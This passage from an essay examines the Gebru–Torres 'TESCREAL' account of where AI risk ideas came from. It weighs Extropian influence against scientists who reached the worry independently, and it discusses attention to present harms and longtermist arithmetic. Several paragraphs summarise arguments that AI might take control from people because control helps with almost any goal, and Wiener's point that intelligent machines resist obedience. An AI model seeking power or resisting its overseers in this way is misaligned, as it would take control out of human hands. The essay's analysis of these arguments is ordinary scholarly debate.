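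Tracing AI risk thinking to a single origin is misleading, as the Cambridge centre shows. Tallinn has said that Yudkowsky's writing persuaded him to take the danger seriously, which connects the centre to the old mailing list. But Rees had published a book about threats to civilisation in 2003, and his interest in the subject did not depend on the Extropians.

The lists also influenced the companies building AI. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter in 2023 that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get its early funding and was critical to the decision to start OpenAI. This is good evidence for the fourth step of Gebru and Torres's argument, and it is awkward for Yudkowsky.

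Jaiswal reports their claim that wealthy supporters have put tens of billions of dollars into the TESCREAL movements. That figure does not measure spending on AI risk research. The supporters they list include the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants AI developed faster and has ridiculed people who fear it. Torres acknowledges this split but says the two camps want much the same future. The disagreement Torres describes is over how likely AGI is to kill everyone, which is the main question for anyone studying AI risk.

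Ideology alone can't explain the race to build AGI. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres accepts that profit drives Microsoft and Google, but calls the ideologies equally essential to explaining the race. Torres's claim is more plausible for the years before 2020, when few investors thought AGI would be profitable. Chinese companies with no obvious connection to the Extropians now build similar systems, so profit and rivalry can probably keep the race going whatever started it.

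### People who reached the worry by other routes

Turing, Wiener and Good published their warnings decades before the Extropians organised. Wiener compared machines to slaves at a New York University symposium whose proceedings appeared in 1960. He argued that owners want slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but that the two don't go together well because a more intelligent slave insists more on doing things his own way. Harris quotes the passage in *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022).

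Harris also describes a 1981 article by the political scientist Sam Lehman-Wilzig, who spent about half of it on the threats that powerful AI might pose to humanity. He drew on Wiener, Minsky, science fiction and recent progress in computing. The article received only seven citations before 2007, so it probably had little influence on the mailing lists. Evidently, people who knew something about computers could arrive at the worry on their own.

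Good's work supports the case against transhumanist origins less well than it first appears to. In 1962 he hoped for specially bred geniuses, so an interest in breeding cleverer people appeared alongside the idea of an intelligence explosion before the Extropian movement existed. But his argument about machines designing machines doesn't depend on that interest, and would be just as strong or weak without the endnotes about breeding.

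Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook, whose first edition in 1995 raised the question of what would happen if the field succeeded. In 2014 he and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek published a warning about AI. His version of the problem is close to Wiener's warning about badly stated goals. But he also engaged with transhumanist ideas, and the 2010 edition of his textbook discusses Yudkowsky's Friendly AI and Omohundro's chess robot.

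Hinton had thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He changed his mind around 2023 for reasons that came from his own field. Language models worked well, and thousands of identical copies of a model can share what each one learns, which human brains can't do. But he argues that such machines might take control because control helps with almost any goal, which is much the same argument that Omohundro and Bostrom made.

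So a scientist can become worried independently and still borrow the explanation of why AI would be dangerous. This affects how much weight expert agreement deserves. If 20 scientists each concluded from their own work that AI was advancing dangerously fast, their conclusions are 20 pieces of evidence, though hardly independent ones. But if the same book convinced them all that a machine would seek power, their agreement on that point adds little to the book's argument.

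Gebru did not treat the scientists' arrival as evidence against her account. When Bengio wrote about "rogue AI" in 2023 and cited Bostrom, she tweeted that he had "decided to FULLY align himself" with the TESCREAL bundle, as People of Color in Tech (2023) reported. If citing Bostrom is enough to make somebody a member, nobody who has read the literature can count as an outsider, and the claim that these fears belong to the bundle becomes true by definition. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan asks whether the label tells us anything. It is informative when it identifies an actual job, donation or borrowed argument, but much less so when it is used in place of such evidence.

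### Whether an idea's origin affects its truth

Galton, who founded eugenics, also introduced correlation, the standard measure of how closely two quantities vary together. Researchers use it to detect racial discrimination, and his reasons for inventing it don't affect whether it works. Likewise, if AI risk thinking has an unpleasant history, that doesn't show that a superintelligence would leave people alone.

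Another problem with discounting the fear of AI because of its Extropian origins is that the same objection would apply equally to some of the best-known reasons for not being afraid. Hanson, who thought AIs could police one another, and More, who wanted to embrace the technology, were as much a part of the list as Bostrom and Yudkowsky.

In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) says that people who want less discussion of extinction should explain why the risk isn't real, and complains that they rarely do. He is a mathematician who places himself mostly on the AI safety side. It is fair to ask this of critics who call the danger a ghost story, as some have, but it doesn't answer those who grant that the danger may be real and object to how much attention it gets.

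The origin of these ideas also bears on their truth in one way. Much of the case about superintelligence rests on personal judgements of probability, which outsiders can't check as they could a proof. If people who say there is a 50% chance of disaster mostly learned to think about AI from one another, outsiders should give those numbers less weight and rely more on evidence they can examine themselves, such as what AI systems do in tests.

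### Who benefits, and which risks get attention

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded, says that the movement to build AGI uses the language of safety to evade accountability. A company that presents itself as protecting humanity's future may find it easier to raise money and to deflect questions about underpaid workers or copied art. But warnings can also cause problems for companies, which now have to explain why they are building something they call dangerous. Researchers on both sides compete for funding too, so all of them can be accused of self-interest.

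Häggström points out that whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms depends on whether total attention is fixed. Suppose people give 100 units of attention to the dangers of AI, 80 to present harms and 20 to extinction. If attention to extinction rises to 60 and the total doesn't change, present harms get only 40. But if talk of extinction raises the total to 160, present harms get 100.

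He cites two early studies. Grunewald found that AI ethics gained attention and resources during 2023, after two widely publicised letters about extinction. In an experiment, Friedrich found that people who had first read about AI safety expressed more support for dealing with present harms. Neither study is conclusive. Widespread discussion of ChatGPT in 2023 could explain Grunewald's finding, and the people in Friedrich's experiment might not pay for the work they said they supported.

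A larger total also wouldn't answer the complaint in *Whose Safety?* that harms to black people are "architecturally absent" from the rules for when a company must act. Readers can check this by looking at what triggers action under a company's safety framework. If the company must stop when its model could help to build a weapon, but has no similar duty when the model discriminates, the framework puts the first danger ahead of the second. Discrimination law may cover some of the gap. The history may help to explain this priority, since the people who first wrote about AI safety were thinking about the end of the world rather than discrimination in decisions such as who gets a loan.

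Longtermism can make that preference extreme. Bostrom estimated that the universe we could reach might support 10⁵⁸ digital people. If so, reducing the chance of losing that future by one part in 10⁴⁰ would save, on average, 10¹⁸ lives, more than 100 million times the number of people alive today. By this calculation, nothing that happens to living people could matter as much. Anyone who rejects the calculation, because such tiny probabilities are guesswork or because merely possible people don't count in this way, has a good reason to object to priorities based on it.

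People can worry about AI without accepting longtermism. If there is a 1% chance that AI will kill everyone now alive, the expected number of deaths is about 80 million, without counting any digital people. Gebru and Torres's history gives us reason to ask who estimated that chance and which dangers they left out, but no reason to think it is lower than 1%.
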